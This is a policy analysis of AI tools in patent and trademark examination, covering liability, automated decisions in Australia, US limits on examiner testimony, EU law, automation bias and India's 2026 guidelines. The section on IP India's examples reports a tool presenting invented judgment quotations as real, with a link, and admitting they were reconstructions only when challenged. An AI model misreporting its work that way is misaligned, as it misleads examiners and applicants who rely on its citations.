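The company that supplied the AI tool has very few legal duties to applicants or their competitors, because its contract is with the office. In the United States, courts generally reject negligence claims between parties with no contract when the only loss is financial. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it lets individuals claim only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover a company's lost patent rights.

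The supplier's duties to the office depend on their contract, and if the office built the tool itself, there may be no supplier to pursue. *Computerised Decision-Making* (2018), a post on the patent attorney's blog Patentology, describes both kinds of tool at Australia's office in 2018. The office's public trademark image search used a commercial product, TrademarkVision, while its staff were developing a tool to find conflicting marks, trained on examiners' adverse reports.

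Even the best program in the test by Wang and colleagues missed many references, so a supplier would be unwise to promise that its search tool finds every relevant document. An office could reasonably ask for narrower promises, such as a minimum score on a test set that the office keeps secret, notice before each change to the ranking model, and logs of what the tool returned. Without terms like these, the office would have difficulty showing that the missing catalogue was a breach of contract.

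### Australian decisions made by computer programs

Australia allows a computer program to make the decision itself. Section 223A of the Patents Act permits the Commissioner of Patents to arrange for programs to make any decision, exercise any power or meet any obligation that the Act assigns to the Commissioner. The programs must be under the Commissioner's control, and the Commissioner "is taken to have" made any decision they make, a legal rule called attribution. Patentology reports that almost identical provisions for trademarks, designs and plant varieties took effect on 24 August 2018.

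The Australian tax case *Pintarich* (2018) shows why such a rule may be necessary. A taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement of his debt. Most of the judges held that the letter wasn't a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. If the output of a patent office's program were treated the same way, an applicant might have no decision to rely on or appeal against.

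The original plan was much narrower. IP Australia, the country's patent and trademark office, proposed automating only simple decisions that involve no judgement, and wanted regulations to list them. Its consultation paper's examples included updating the register, issuing certificates and renewing rights. They also included decisions that depended on nobody objecting, such as registering a trademark after the opposition period has passed. An official handling a request for extra time had to consider it, advertise it, and then return to it weeks later to grant it (IP Australia, 2015). A program could take over the last step if nobody opposed the request.

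Parliament did not list the decisions a program could make. The government argued in its explanatory memorandum that computing was improving so quickly that Parliament or ministers would have to keep amending any list. Critics had asked for limits on which decisions a program could make, and for an extra right to be heard. IP Australia rejected both requests and promised a governance framework instead. The power to automate decisions therefore covers refusing a patent for obviousness as well as sending a certificate.

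There is little sign that IP Australia uses the power in that way. In *Computerised IP decision-making*, a note on the bill, the law firm AJ Park expected programs to handle cases that need little or no human judgement. ANAO, the national audit office, describes the AI tools in Australian patent examination as a source of information for examiners. It found their design and deployment largely effective, but strategic oversight not yet fully established. Australia has also told WIPO that it uses a service to classify patent applications automatically, which is a different task from refusing them.

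The Patents Act doesn't require the Commissioner to publish which decisions programs make. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for people who prepare Australian federal laws, recommends including this duty in new legislation as good practice. The Australian information commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies publish their policies on when and how they automate decisions. A clear public list of automated decisions would help applicants more than a general policy, because applicants need to know whether a person considered their own request.

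The Commissioner can replace a program's decision after concluding that it is "incorrect". If a tribunal could review the original decision, it can review the replacement too. For trademarks, IP Australia's *Rights of appeal from decisions of the Registrar* confirms that an applicant can appeal a rejection to the federal courts. IP Australia also told its critics that anyone who thought a program had made a mistake could contact staff.

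These corrections work best for simple decisions. If a program miscounts the days in a deadline, an official can see the error. If a program decides that reversing the scraper was obvious, two careful officials might disagree about whether the decision is incorrect. Even if it is, the Act provides only that the Commissioner "may" replace it. Someone also has to notice the mistake, and Patentology points out that this will often be an attorney whose time the applicant pays for. Automation could therefore save the office money but cost applicants more.

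The power to replace decisions may not help with a computer-written examination report either. The report lists objections but doesn't accept or reject the application, so it isn't a decision. The applicant would probably have to answer the objections in the usual way.

Attribution makes it clearer who has authority. The office can't avoid an appeal by arguing that nobody decided, and responsibility falls on the official who controls the program, not on an examiner who only received its output. But attribution doesn't make compensation available, because section 20 still excludes liability. It also doesn't show that anyone thought about the case, since the Commissioner may never have heard of the application.

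How much that matters depends on what the program did. When nobody opposes a trademark, an examiner has already made the important decision by judging the mark, and the program only has to wait for a date to pass before taking the final step. If an examiner signs a US office action without reading it, the program has made the important decision, even though a human signed it.

### What an applicant can find out

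An applicant's attorney can telephone a US patent examiner with questions, but examiners stop answering them once the patent issues. USPTO's *Office Personnel Not To Express Opinion on Validity, Patentability, Expiration Date*, a section of the US examination manual, forbids examiners to discuss whether they considered a particular document or how widely they searched; the file "must speak for itself". An older edition of the USPTO trademark manual has a similar rule for registrations.

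An examiner needs the USPTO's permission to testify in court and may then describe only facts. The agency doesn't allow questions about the examiner's expertise, conversations with colleagues, reliance on particular facts, or compliance with the manual. It also bars questions about how, and how thoroughly, the examiner studied the material. An examiner who testifies in breach of the policy faces dismissal.

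Courts have set a similar limit on examiners' testimony. *Standard Packaging Corporation v. Curwood, Inc.* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1973) describes earlier cases in which judges made examiners testify about facts but protected their reasons and mental processes. A lawyer might therefore be allowed to ask B whether he ran an AI search on a particular day, but probably not whether he relied on it or looked anywhere else.

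The rule that "the one who decides must hear" comes from *Morgan v. United States*, a 1936 US Supreme Court decision in a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. It means that an official has to consider the evidence personally. When the case came back in 1941, the court held that nobody should have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record. Officials therefore have a duty to think about each case, but their own testimony, which is the best evidence of whether they did, is usually unavailable.

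In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court made a narrow exception, allowing officials to be questioned about how they reached a decision after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A log showing that an examiner adopted 40 AI drafts in an hour might meet that standard, but one missed catalogue would not.

The restriction is sensible because, without it, companies fighting over valuable patents could summon examiners who handled the applications ten years earlier and remember nothing about them. Recording what the tool did at the time would be better than asking the examiner later. The USPTO's search histories already do this for AI searches, but the rules for recording searches don't cover an AI summary that the examiner read first.

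Other offices also keep preparatory work confidential. The EPO excludes draft decisions and other internal documents used to prepare them from its public files, and this exclusion would probably cover an AI draft. India's Patents Act keeps the examiner's report to the Controller confidential unless a court orders its release. SpicyIP's *AI in the Patent Office*, a post on an Indian intellectual property blog, warns that applicants may not know how an AI tool matched their claim to earlier documents, and that if the tool misses a feature, the mistake could become part of the examiner's own reasoning. Under IP India's guidelines, records of AI use may be kept, and the office may disclose them.

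This secrecy may matter less to a refused applicant than it seems, because an appeal tests whether the reasons for the refusal are right. If the novelty rejection over the gelato patent is wrong because a timer controls the blade, the company can win without knowing that a model wrote the claim chart. If the rejection is right, proving that the examiner barely read it wouldn't make the machine new. But the company does lose a useful warning, since an attorney who knew that a model had drafted the chart would check every row against the full patent.

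Competitors who challenge a granted patent have even less to gain from proving that the examiner relied on AI. In *Magnivision v. Bonneau* (1997), the US appeals court for patent cases held that procedural lapses during examination are not grounds for invalidating a patent. A competitor who proved that B stopped after reading 20 search results would still need to find the 1998 catalogue.

Under *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011), the competitor would also need clear and convincing evidence, the same standard that applies to a carefully examined patent. But the Supreme Court accepted that evidence the USPTO never considered may carry more weight, so a search history showing that the catalogue wasn't in the AI results could help the competitor a little.

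### What applicants' representatives must check

US rules are stricter about AI-written documents filed with the office. Suppose the company's attorney uses a language model to write the reply about the timer. USPTO guidance (2024) requires her to insert her own signature, and a secretary can't type it for her even if she asks. By signing, she certifies that what she states from her own knowledge is true and that she believes the rest. She also certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into whether evidence supports the factual claims and the law supports the legal arguments.

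These rules predate language models and also apply to trademark filings. The USPTO relies on them to ensure that a person has reviewed any AI draft and believes it. An attorney who files a reply with an invented citation can't use the software as an excuse, and may face sanctions if she failed to make a check that the circumstances called for. Knowingly making a false statement to the office can be a crime.

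An examiner who sends out an office action with an invented citation has also failed to do the job properly, but the office usually just withdraws the rejection. The applicant may have paid an attorney to look for a document that doesn't exist, and nobody reimburses the fee.

One reason to treat attorneys and examiners differently is that an attorney works for a client who wants the patent, while an examiner has no stake in the result and works under supervision. Another is that the USPTO depends on applicants for facts it can't easily check, such as test results.

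Still, "reasonable inquiry" would be a useful standard for examiners. It depends on what the signer knew, so someone using a tool with a record of inventing citations would have to check more than someone using a reliable one. B would have to look beyond the AI list if he knew the tool was weak on scanned catalogues. The standard wouldn't prove that he had done so, just as the attorney's signature doesn't prove that she read every page.

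### EU rules on AI and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The list adopted in 2024 includes AI for hiring, education, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, but doesn't mention patent or trademark examination. One entry covers systems that help a judicial authority research facts and law. It would be hard to argue that this entry includes EUIPO's boards of appeal, because EU courts have treated those boards as part of the administration.

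EUIPO is an EU agency, so the Act applies to it, but the high-risk rules generally wouldn't cover its examination tools. Those rules include a requirement that human overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The EPO is in a different position because it belongs to a separate international organisation, not to the EU. That organisation was created by its own treaty, and its members include Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

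EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. It appears in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers national patent offices in the EU, and in a separate regulation for EU bodies such as EUIPO. The EPO has its own data protection rules.

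The right belongs to human beings, so the ice cream company couldn't use it. An inventor or shopkeeper who applied in their own name might be able to, but the office would answer that the decision was not solely automated because an examiner had signed the refusal.

That answer may not always be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. An individual applicant could argue that the same applies to AI-drafted refusals if examiners nearly always adopt them. The argument would be weaker for an AI-generated list of search results, because the examiner still has to read the documents and decide what they disclose.

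### The moral crumple zone

Crootof and colleagues took the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about operators who get blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots failed to recover control. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height, and the cockpit gave them confusing signals during the emergency. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed the automation and the cockpit.

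In a patent office, the objection would be that B signs for a ranking he didn't design and can't inspect, from a tool the office requires him to use. The people who chose the tool, approved its accuracy and set his deadlines don't sign anything. The same objection could apply to IP India's statement that using AI doesn't transfer responsibility, if the officers have no say over the tools.

Defenders of personal responsibility can reply that B had much more control than those pilots. He had hours instead of minutes, could have searched elsewhere, and was free to ignore the list. If offices stopped holding examiners responsible, examiners would have less reason to check. Applicants also benefit from having a named person who must listen to their arguments and can change the result.

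This reply is convincing for mistakes that an examiner can reasonably find. Examiner C had both patents open and could have questioned whether an ice cream engineer would look at a dough mixer. The reply is much less convincing for Examiner B, because the tool gave him no reason to suspect that the catalogue existed, especially if he had no time for a second search. Responsibility for that kind of failure fits better with the managers who can test the tool, warn examiners about its gaps and give them more time.

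A bad patent also differs from a crash because it may never be investigated. Crash investigators look for a cause, and the operator is the easiest person to blame. B is protected from lawsuits and from most questions. His supervisor may never learn about the catalogue, and a court that cancels the patent years later need not ask how he missed it. Much of the cost falls on the competitor that had to find the catalogue and pay for the case.

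## Whether examiners catch the mistakes of their tools

Examiner B read his 20 documents carefully but missed the 1998 catalogue because it wasn't among them. An office that relies on examiners to correct their tools needs to know how often they notice that a document is missing, as well as how often they reject a wrong result.

### Wrong results and missing ones

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. An examiner who adopts the gelato claim chart without noticing the timer makes an error of commission. B made an error of omission when he allowed the claim.

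Errors of commission are easier to catch than errors of omission. The examiner can look up the paragraph number in the chart, and if she doesn't, the company's attorney probably will, because a wrong rejection costs the company money. When a document is missing, there is nothing to look up, and the company has no reason to complain. B will probably never hear about the catalogue, so he has no reason to search differently next time.

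AI search also removes a warning sign. If a keyword search returns only three documents, the examiner may suspect that the keywords were wrong. A similarity search can rank every document in the collection, so it always returns a full page of results, even when the best document is ranked 4,000th.

Some examiners notice when a tool performs badly. In *Bureaucratic Backchannel*, Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) studied r/PatentExaminer, a Reddit forum with more than 11,000 members where USPTO staff discuss their work. They used a language model to sort 4,034 threads, then read the 134 about AI. Before the USPTO banned outside language models, some examiners had tried them for prior art searches and found the results misleading or made up. Others found ChatGPT useful for wording their search queries.

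These examiners caught errors of commission, although people are more likely to post about mistakes they caught than about ones they missed. Forum users also described the USPTO's similarity search as unreliable, and some said they rarely used it. Ignoring the tool prevents overreliance, but the examiner also misses whatever it would have found. Since October 2025, most patent examiners have had to run the search, but they can still pay little attention to the results.

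The forum is weak evidence about examiners in general. Some users may not work at the USPTO, those who do may not be typical, and people may not describe their own work accurately. But some users recognized a possible source of mistakes. When discussing proposed tools, they raised the quality of optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into searchable text. A tool could miss an old appliance catalogue if the character recognition is poor.

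### What expertise adds to a machine search

In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) report the experiment closest to an examiner's work, a test of prior art searching with a machine-learning tool that has incomplete information about an application. They point out that applicants may create these gaps strategically. An applicant might, for instance, describe a familiar machine in unfamiliar words, which makes the closest earlier documents harder to find.

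The participants were graduate students, not working examiners. They searched for prior art against a patent application, some with a machine-learning tool and others with an older keyword tool, and some received advice from an expert in the field. The machine-learning tool favoured documents whose wording resembled the claims, and users needed knowledge of the field to find the most relevant ones. The researchers also found that users needed skills suited to the generation of search technology they were using, so experience with keyword searching may not fully prepare someone for an AI tool.

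In the ice cream case, the attorney might call the scraper a "bidirectional interface-clearing member". A text-matching tool would then rank other patents written in that style higher. An examiner who knows the field would recognise a scraper and think of dough mixers and old catalogues.

The results support keeping specialists involved, but they don't show that specialists will use their knowledge when a list of results is already on the screen. B knows the field at least as well as a student with an expert's advice, and he still stopped at item 20. The students were also doing an exercise and didn't have an examiner's training or workload. Search technology has changed a lot since 2020, and current models are better at matching different words for the same thing, although strategic wording can still mislead them.

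### Professionals with wrong advice

Researchers have tested reactions to wrong AI advice more often with doctors than with government officials. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, six written cases each with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice without planted errors, while the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases.

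The doctors with correct advice scored about 85 percent on diagnostic accuracy, and those with some wrong advice scored about 73 percent. If the planted errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by roughly twice that 12-point gap, to around 60 percent. The training therefore didn't prevent automation bias, but the doctors still did much better than they would have by accepting every wrong suggestion.

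A doctor who is shown a wrong diagnosis can check it against the patient's symptoms, just as an examiner can check a claim chart against a patent. The study is therefore more relevant to Examiner C, who reviews drafts, than to Examiner B. The trial was also small and used written cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse, presumably because they overruled it when it was right.

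Human review should work better for search than it did in these experiments on average, provided examiners add their own search to the tool's. In many of the experiments, people could replace a right answer with a wrong one, for example when choosing between two diagnoses. An examiner who searches further only adds documents to those the tool found, which takes time but doesn't remove any correct results.

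### An office that improves while its human check adds nothing

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, each of which it should refuse because of one decisive document. The AI tool's list includes that document in 70 percent of cases, and an examiner searching alone finds it in 60 percent. For simplicity, assume that examiners always recognise the document when it is on the list, and that documents the tool misses are no harder for them to find than any others.

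The list omits 30 percent of the documents, and the examiner misses 40 percent of those. This leaves 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 percent, of the documents unfound, so an examiner who also searches beyond the list finds 88 percent. If half the examiners rely only on the list, that half finds 70 percent, and the office finds 79 percent on average.

| How examiners work | Decisive documents found | Found only by the examiner's own search |
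|---|---|---|
| No AI tool | 600 | 600 |
| Everyone reads the list and stops | 700 | 0 |
| Half stop, half also search independently | 790 | 90 |
| Everyone reads the list and also searches independently | 880 | 180 |

If every examiner stops at the list, all 700 documents the office finds come from the list, and the examiners find none that it missed. The office still finds 100 more documents than it did before it had the tool, so it could truthfully announce that its searches had improved and that an examiner had made every final decision.

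The office would lose even this improvement if examiners overlooked the decisive document on the list one time in seven and never searched elsewhere. It would then find only 600 documents, the same number as without the tool.

The figure of 880 is probably too high because a tool trained on examiners' citations is likely to miss some of the same documents they do. If examiners can find only 30 percent of the documents missing from the list, the office finds 790 even when every examiner searches. Hiring more examiners with the same habits would help less than hiring a few who know where to find old catalogues.

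Stopping at the list can also feel like good judgement. If the example includes another 1,000 applications for which no decisive document exists, examiners find nothing decisive on 1,300 of the 2,000 lists. The tool missed a document in 300 of these cases, and there was none to find in the other 1,000. An examiner who always stops at these lists is right 77 percent of the time, while one who keeps searching finds a decisive document only 14 percent of the time. After a few months of mostly fruitless searches, even a conscientious examiner might start to trust the list.

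An office could estimate how much its examiners add by comparing the documents they cite with those near the top of the AI list. In the invented office, about 20 percent of the decisive documents come from outside the list if all examiners search, 11 percent if half do and none if they all stop. Outsiders could make a similar comparison using the USPTO's search histories. A fall in the share from outside the list might mean that the tool had improved or that examiners had stopped looking. To tell which, the office would have to repeat the searches for a sample of applications.

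### Time to search further

Whether an examiner keeps searching depends partly on the hours available. According to GAO's 2025 audit of patent quality, *Intellectual Property*, the USPTO might allot an examiner 16.6 hours for an application on fishing lures and 27.7 hours for one on satellite communication. A junior examiner might get 30.2 hours for the fishing lures, more than double the most senior examiner's allotment.

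Suppose each further search in the invented office takes four hours. The 1,300 searches would take 5,200 hours and find 180 documents. That is about 29 hours for each extra document, which is more than the total time allowed for a fishing lure application. The extra searches may still be worthwhile, because one bad patent can lead to an expensive lawsuit. But the office pays for them, while competitors and the public get most of the benefit.

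The USPTO measures examiners' output in units called counts. A first office action earns 1.25 counts and later steps earn at most 0.5, so examiners have a reason to do their most careful work at the start. But B made his mistake later, after the company had moved the temperature sensor into claim 1. He needed to do a new search for a sensor in a scraper blade, at a stage when examiners get much less credit no matter how much work they do.

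In six focus groups, nearly 50 randomly selected examiners told GAO that they put output ahead of quality. Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025), a commentary on the audit, adds that examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. GAO reported the same emphasis on output in 2016, before the USPTO had its current AI tools.

Supervisors are poorly placed to correct this. GAO found that they do not have to choose the work they review at random and can leave some errors out of an examiner's evaluation. An examiner can receive a passing rating for quality even if every piece of reviewed work contains an error. These reviews probably make examiners' work look better than it is, and a missing catalogue is among the errors they are least likely to reveal.

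In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied how examiners' decisions changed as promotions reduced their time per application. With less time, examiners cited less prior art and granted more patents, and the evidence suggested that some of the additional patents were weak. Promotion also changes an examiner's experience and authority, which makes the effect of time harder to isolate. But the finding fits how examination works, because an examiner needs evidence to reject a claim and will tend to allow it if time runs out before they find any.

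Frakes and Wasserman's research predates the USPTO's AI search. A good search tool could weaken the link between examination time and grants by finding the best documents within minutes, unless managers respond by further cutting the time allowed per application.

The USPTO has since raised the minimum that examiners must meet from 95 to 100 percent of their production goals, according to Mondaq's *What Do Policy Changes At The USPTO Mean For Patent Prosecution*. For an application allotted 16.6 hours, the old rule effectively let an examiner take about 17.5 hours and still meet the minimum. The change removes about 50 minutes, which might have been enough time to look quickly through some trade catalogues.

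Examiners also now get production credit for only one interview with the applicant in each round of examination, unless a supervisor approves more. An interview is one of the few times anyone questions an examiner's reading of a document before a decision. If AI agents are to speed up examination through more telephone calls, as Schindler told Graham, the USPTO will probably need to give examiners credit for those calls.

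The USPTO is relying on heavier workloads, reduced training and wider AI search to cut its backlog below 599,000 applications, a level it last saw in 2020. GAO's audit of 5 November 2026 found that the agency is unlikely to get there before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave, even if those who stay do more. Attrition was still 7.6 percent over the 12 months to August 2026, or nearly 700 of about 9,000 examiners.

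The examiners' union, former officials and others told GAO that the extra work and reduced training could keep attrition high and lower the quality of examination. The union has an interest in lighter workloads, and these are predictions rather than measurements of patents granted in 2026. Still, if knowledge of the field is what compensates for an AI tool's bias, as Choudhury and colleagues suggest, an office that loses experienced examiners and trains their replacements less weakens its main protection against the tool's mistakes.

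### Can checking restore an independent judgement?

In an August 2026 post, SpicyIP argued that checking an AI output may not remove its influence on the examiner. It was responding to new IP India guidelines that let examiners use AI for a preliminary comparison between a claim and earlier documents. The guidelines require the examiner to then verify each match against the document and reach an independent conclusion.

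SpicyIP objects that by then the examiner has already seen how the AI divided the claim and which passages it matched to each part. The examiner may then ask only whether each match is defensible. The match with the gelato machine's reversing blade arguably is, so an examiner could check it honestly and still end up with the software's interpretation.

The post raises a similar concern about whether an application describes the invention well enough. If an AI tool lists six "gaps" in the ice cream company's description, the examiner may start looking for deficiencies. But the description is good enough if an engineer could fill all six gaps from ordinary knowledge.

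This argument comes from psychology and isn't backed by an experiment on examiners. The Pakistani trial shows that wrong advice can mislead trained people, though the doctors rejected some of it. AI can also influence examiners for the better, since a correct match may draw their attention to a passage they would have skipped. Examiners have always worked under some influence, because they usually start with a description by an applicant who wants the patent. An office can try to make wrong outputs easier to reject, but it can't reasonably aim to remove all influence.

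#### Searching first and looking later

SpicyIP suggests that IP India should require examiners to review the prior art themselves before they see the AI's comparison. For the gelato patent, the examiner would fill in her own claim chart and then compare it with the model's. If her chart includes the timer and the model's doesn't, the disagreement is easy to see.

An experiment outside patent law gives this idea some support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI suggestion, including having them make their own choice first. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. But participants tended to dislike the methods that worked best. The participants were members of the public choosing ingredients for meals, so the result may not carry over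 to experts on a deadline.

Reviewing documents first protects the examiner's reading of them, but if the AI chose those documents, it doesn't reveal the ones the AI missed. To find those, the examiner has to search before seeing the list, as Examiner A did, which takes more time. In the invented office, examiners who read the list first need a further search for 1,300 of the 2,000 applications, while those who search first must do so for all 2,000. The 700 additional searches take four hours each, adding 2,800 hours.

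The extra hours are justified only if seeing the list makes later searches worse, because otherwise searching first finds no additional documents. Suppose examiners who have read the list find 40 percent of the missing documents instead of 60 percent. Searching first then finds 60 more documents, at about 47 extra hours each. An office could test whether the list has this effect by randomly assigning examiners to search before or after reading it on a few hundred applications.

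A quicker version would have the examiner spend ten minutes writing down where the best prior art is likely to be before opening the list. B might have written "old appliance catalogues", which would have reminded him to look there when the list contained only patents. The software could hide the list until the examiner saves the note. A hurried examiner could type anything to get past this step, so supervisors would need to read some of the notes.

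#### Planting errors

Airport security uses a version of this method. Software adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and then reports whether the screener spotted them. The test keeps screeners alert for something they rarely see and gives them feedback that ordinary work doesn't provide.

A patent office that tested examiners by removing a decisive document from an AI-generated list would have to reveal the document before the examiner sent anything to the applicant, or use old applications. If the examiner recognised an old application, the result would be useless. Such tests would also give examiners practice at noticing omissions.

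The tests could also compare methods. An office would need about 95 tests in each group to distinguish a group that finds 60 percent of the missing documents from one that finds 40 percent, at the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent significance. A large office could run that many. It should first use the results to improve its tools and schedules, and only later to rate examiners' performance. Otherwise, examiners will concentrate on spotting the tests.

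Planted errors can also test how well examiners check drafts. But wrong paragraph numbers are among the easiest mistakes to find, and an examiner who finds every one may still miss the mistake about the timer. A useful test would include an accurate quotation that doesn't prove the point. According to Mondaq, the USPTO plans to add confidence indicators to its drafting tool, but they would be little help with such a quotation if they showed high confidence in it.

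#### A second reader

If a second examiner in the invented office also searches independently and finds 60 percent of the decisive documents, the tool and both examiners together miss only 4.8 percent (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.048), so the office finds about 95 percent instead of 88. A second examiner who only reads the AI list adds nothing to the 88 percent. If both examiners stop at the list, the office finds only 70 percent, even though two examiners sign. The same problem could arise in the EPO's three-member divisions if the other two members look only at the documents the first member selected.

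Most offices could not afford a second full search of every application, but they could afford one for a random sample. The USPTO granted about 365,000 patents in fiscal year 2024. A second examiner could repeat the search for 2 percent of these applications before grant, without seeing the AI list or the first examiner's citations. At four hours per search, this would take about 29,000 hours, the work of roughly 16 full-time examiners.

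## The safeguards offices have adopted

Repeating a random sample of searches would show an office how much its examiners miss. India's patent office and the USPTO have publicly described mostly other safeguards, such as written rules, records, committees and audits. These cost less than a second search, but they depend on examiners and managers following them.

### India's rules for examiners

Intellectual Property India's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Patent Examination Procedures*, dated 7 August 2026, cover patent work from first screening to drafting, but not trademarks.

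IP India generally uses "shall" for what an examiner or Controller must do and "may" for what the office itself might do. For example, it requires examiners to check AI output but leaves checks on the examiners optional.

Officers must manually review any use of AI that could influence a search or examination. They can adopt the output only when they are "personally satisfied" that it is correct, relevant and appropriate. Within those limits, they may use AI for eleven tasks, including suggesting technical codes and search terms, translating documents, looking for unclear claims and making a preliminary comparison with the prior art.

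The conditions depend on the task. If an examiner asks a tool to split claim 1 of the ice cream application into its features, she must reread the claim before using the list to search. If she asks for a preliminary view on novelty, she must check each match against the earlier patent, including its drawings and the surrounding text "where necessary".

With the gelato claim chart, that condition would lead her to the timer only if she decided she needed to read past the accurate quotation.

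The rule for polishing a letter is stricter, since the officer must prepare the reasoning first and may then use AI only for grammar and readability. SpicyIP wanted examiners to work in this order when they compare claims with the prior art, but IP India requires it only when AI polishes the wording. The rule is hard to reconcile with the section on unclear claims, which lets AI suggest a draft objection for the officer to rewrite if necessary.

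For searches, the officer must frame the query carefully, assess the results by hand and choose the final documents personally. Trying different queries is optional, and no rule requires a search outside the AI tool. Examiner B could therefore follow all these rules and still miss the 1998 catalogue. But IP India warns that AI tools cover non-patent literature incompletely and have limited ability to understand drawings, which would have given B a reason to look for old catalogues.

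The guidelines prohibit six uses:

- entering unpublished applications, confidential records or internal deliberations into public AI tools
- using AI as a substitute for the officer's own thinking on matters such as novelty, inventive step and clarity
- issuing office actions, hearing notices or decisions based solely on AI output, without adequate human oversight
- citing judgments, earlier documents or other references that AI suggested, without checking an authentic source
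- using AI text in official letters before the officer has reviewed, corrected and adopted it
- relying solely on AI for decisions that affect the rights of applicants, patent owners or others, especially in disputes between opposing parties

The ban on unchecked citations is the easiest to apply. The officer must find the exact passage in the original or discard the citation. The bans that use the word "solely" are much less clear. Examiner C checked the quotations in a model's draft before adopting it, so C did not rely solely on AI, even though C never considered whether an ice cream engineer would look at a dough mixer. C may have broken the second ban, but a supervisor would find it hard to prove what C had thought about.

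The ban on public tools protects applicants who might still withdraw an application and keep the invention secret. In India, examination normally starts after publication, so the ban matters most for early classification and for the office's own notes and drafts. Officers may enter unpublished material only into approved internal tools or secure environments, and must not enter it if they are unsure whether a tool is allowed.

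### IP India's examples of AI mistakes

IP India attached 34 pages of examples, prepared with unnamed public and private AI tools. In one example, a tool compared an earlier suturing device with a claim to a needle holder for keyhole surgery. The claim required the straight and curved parts of the holder's shaft to be detachable from each other.

The first prompt was to treat the two parts of the earlier device as one attached structure, and the tool's answer was that the claim wasn't new. The second was to focus on whether the earlier patent disclosed detachable parts, and this time the answer was that the claim was new. Intellectual Property India says both answers seem fluent and persuasive at first sight. An examiner who tried only the first prompt would have had a convincing reason to reject the claim.

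In another example, a tester asked the tool for word-for-word quotations from a 2020 patent appeal decision and told it to cross-check them. The tool produced three quotations, and when the tester asked for the source, it repeated them and added a link. It described them as "reconstructions, not direct extracts" only after the tester reported being unable to find them. Telling a model to verify its own work does not replace checking the quotations against the judgment.

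Longer instructions didn't solve the problem either. IP India gave one tool 31 conditions for choosing technical codes, including one against mixing the international scheme with the CPC, but the tool mixed them anyway. Staff had assigned ten international codes to one application, apparently for a crop-spraying drone, and the tool suggested only two of them. Counting exact matches is a harsh test because a neighbouring code can still lead to the right documents, but IP India also judged some of the tool's codes wrong.

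Two models also gave conflicting advice on search terms for a material that removes arsenic from water. One listed "composite filtration media" as a term for a broader search, while the other listed "filtration" as a term to avoid. An examiner needs to know the field to decide which to follow.

One example supports the worry that a tool asked for objections will keep producing them. A claim gave a percentage range for two plant compounds without making clear whether the range applied to each compound or to their total. The tool drafted a reasonable objection. The tester then told it to assume the range applied to the total, which resolved the ambiguity, but the tool rewrote the objection on the ground that the amount of each compound was unclear.

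One tool did succeed, concluding that an application for linked wind turbines didn't describe its gears well enough, which matched the office's decision to refuse it in 2016. But the office picked a case whose outcome it already knew, and one success is little evidence of how often the tool would be right. All the examples are better suited to training, because they show officers how convincing a mistake may look. They are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how common mistakes are.

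### India's records, declarations and committee

IP India may require officers to record significant uses of AI in certain tasks. A record could include the tool's name, the kind of use and the date, and the office may let applicants and others see it. The suggested record doesn't include the prompt or the output. In the needle holder case, the applicant might learn that the examiner used AI to assess novelty, but not which of the two prompts the examiner used. The USPTO's records of AI searches are more useful in this respect because they include the query and the documents retrieved.

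An officer who relies on a machine translation must already disclose this in the reasons on patentability, so the applicant knows to have the passage translated properly. No similar rule covers a claim chart that started as AI output, although a mistake in the chart could matter just as much.

The guidelines include a checklist of eight questions. If the answer to any of them is no, the officer must verify the output further or not use it:

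1. Do the office's guidelines permit this use?
2. Is the material free of unpublished applications, personal data and other confidential content?
3. Is the AI only assisting, and not replacing the examination or decision?
4. Has the officer verified every technical, factual and legal statement?
5. Has the officer checked every cited document, passage and authority?
6. Does the output reflect the technical meaning, the claim language and the intended reasoning?
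7. Is the conclusion still the result of the officer's own thinking?
8. Has the officer recorded the use of AI, where the office requires it?

The second question makes no exception for approved internal tools, although the guidelines allow officers to enter unpublished material into them. A bigger weakness is that none of the eight questions covers what the tool might have left out, so B could honestly answer yes to all of them.

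IP India also proposes a software form that would ask officers whether they used AI and for what purpose. The options include classification, search support and language refinement, but not the preliminary novelty analysis that the guidelines allow. An officer who had used AI for that would have to choose an "other" option. Officers would then declare that no confidential material went into a public tool and that the work reflects their independent review.

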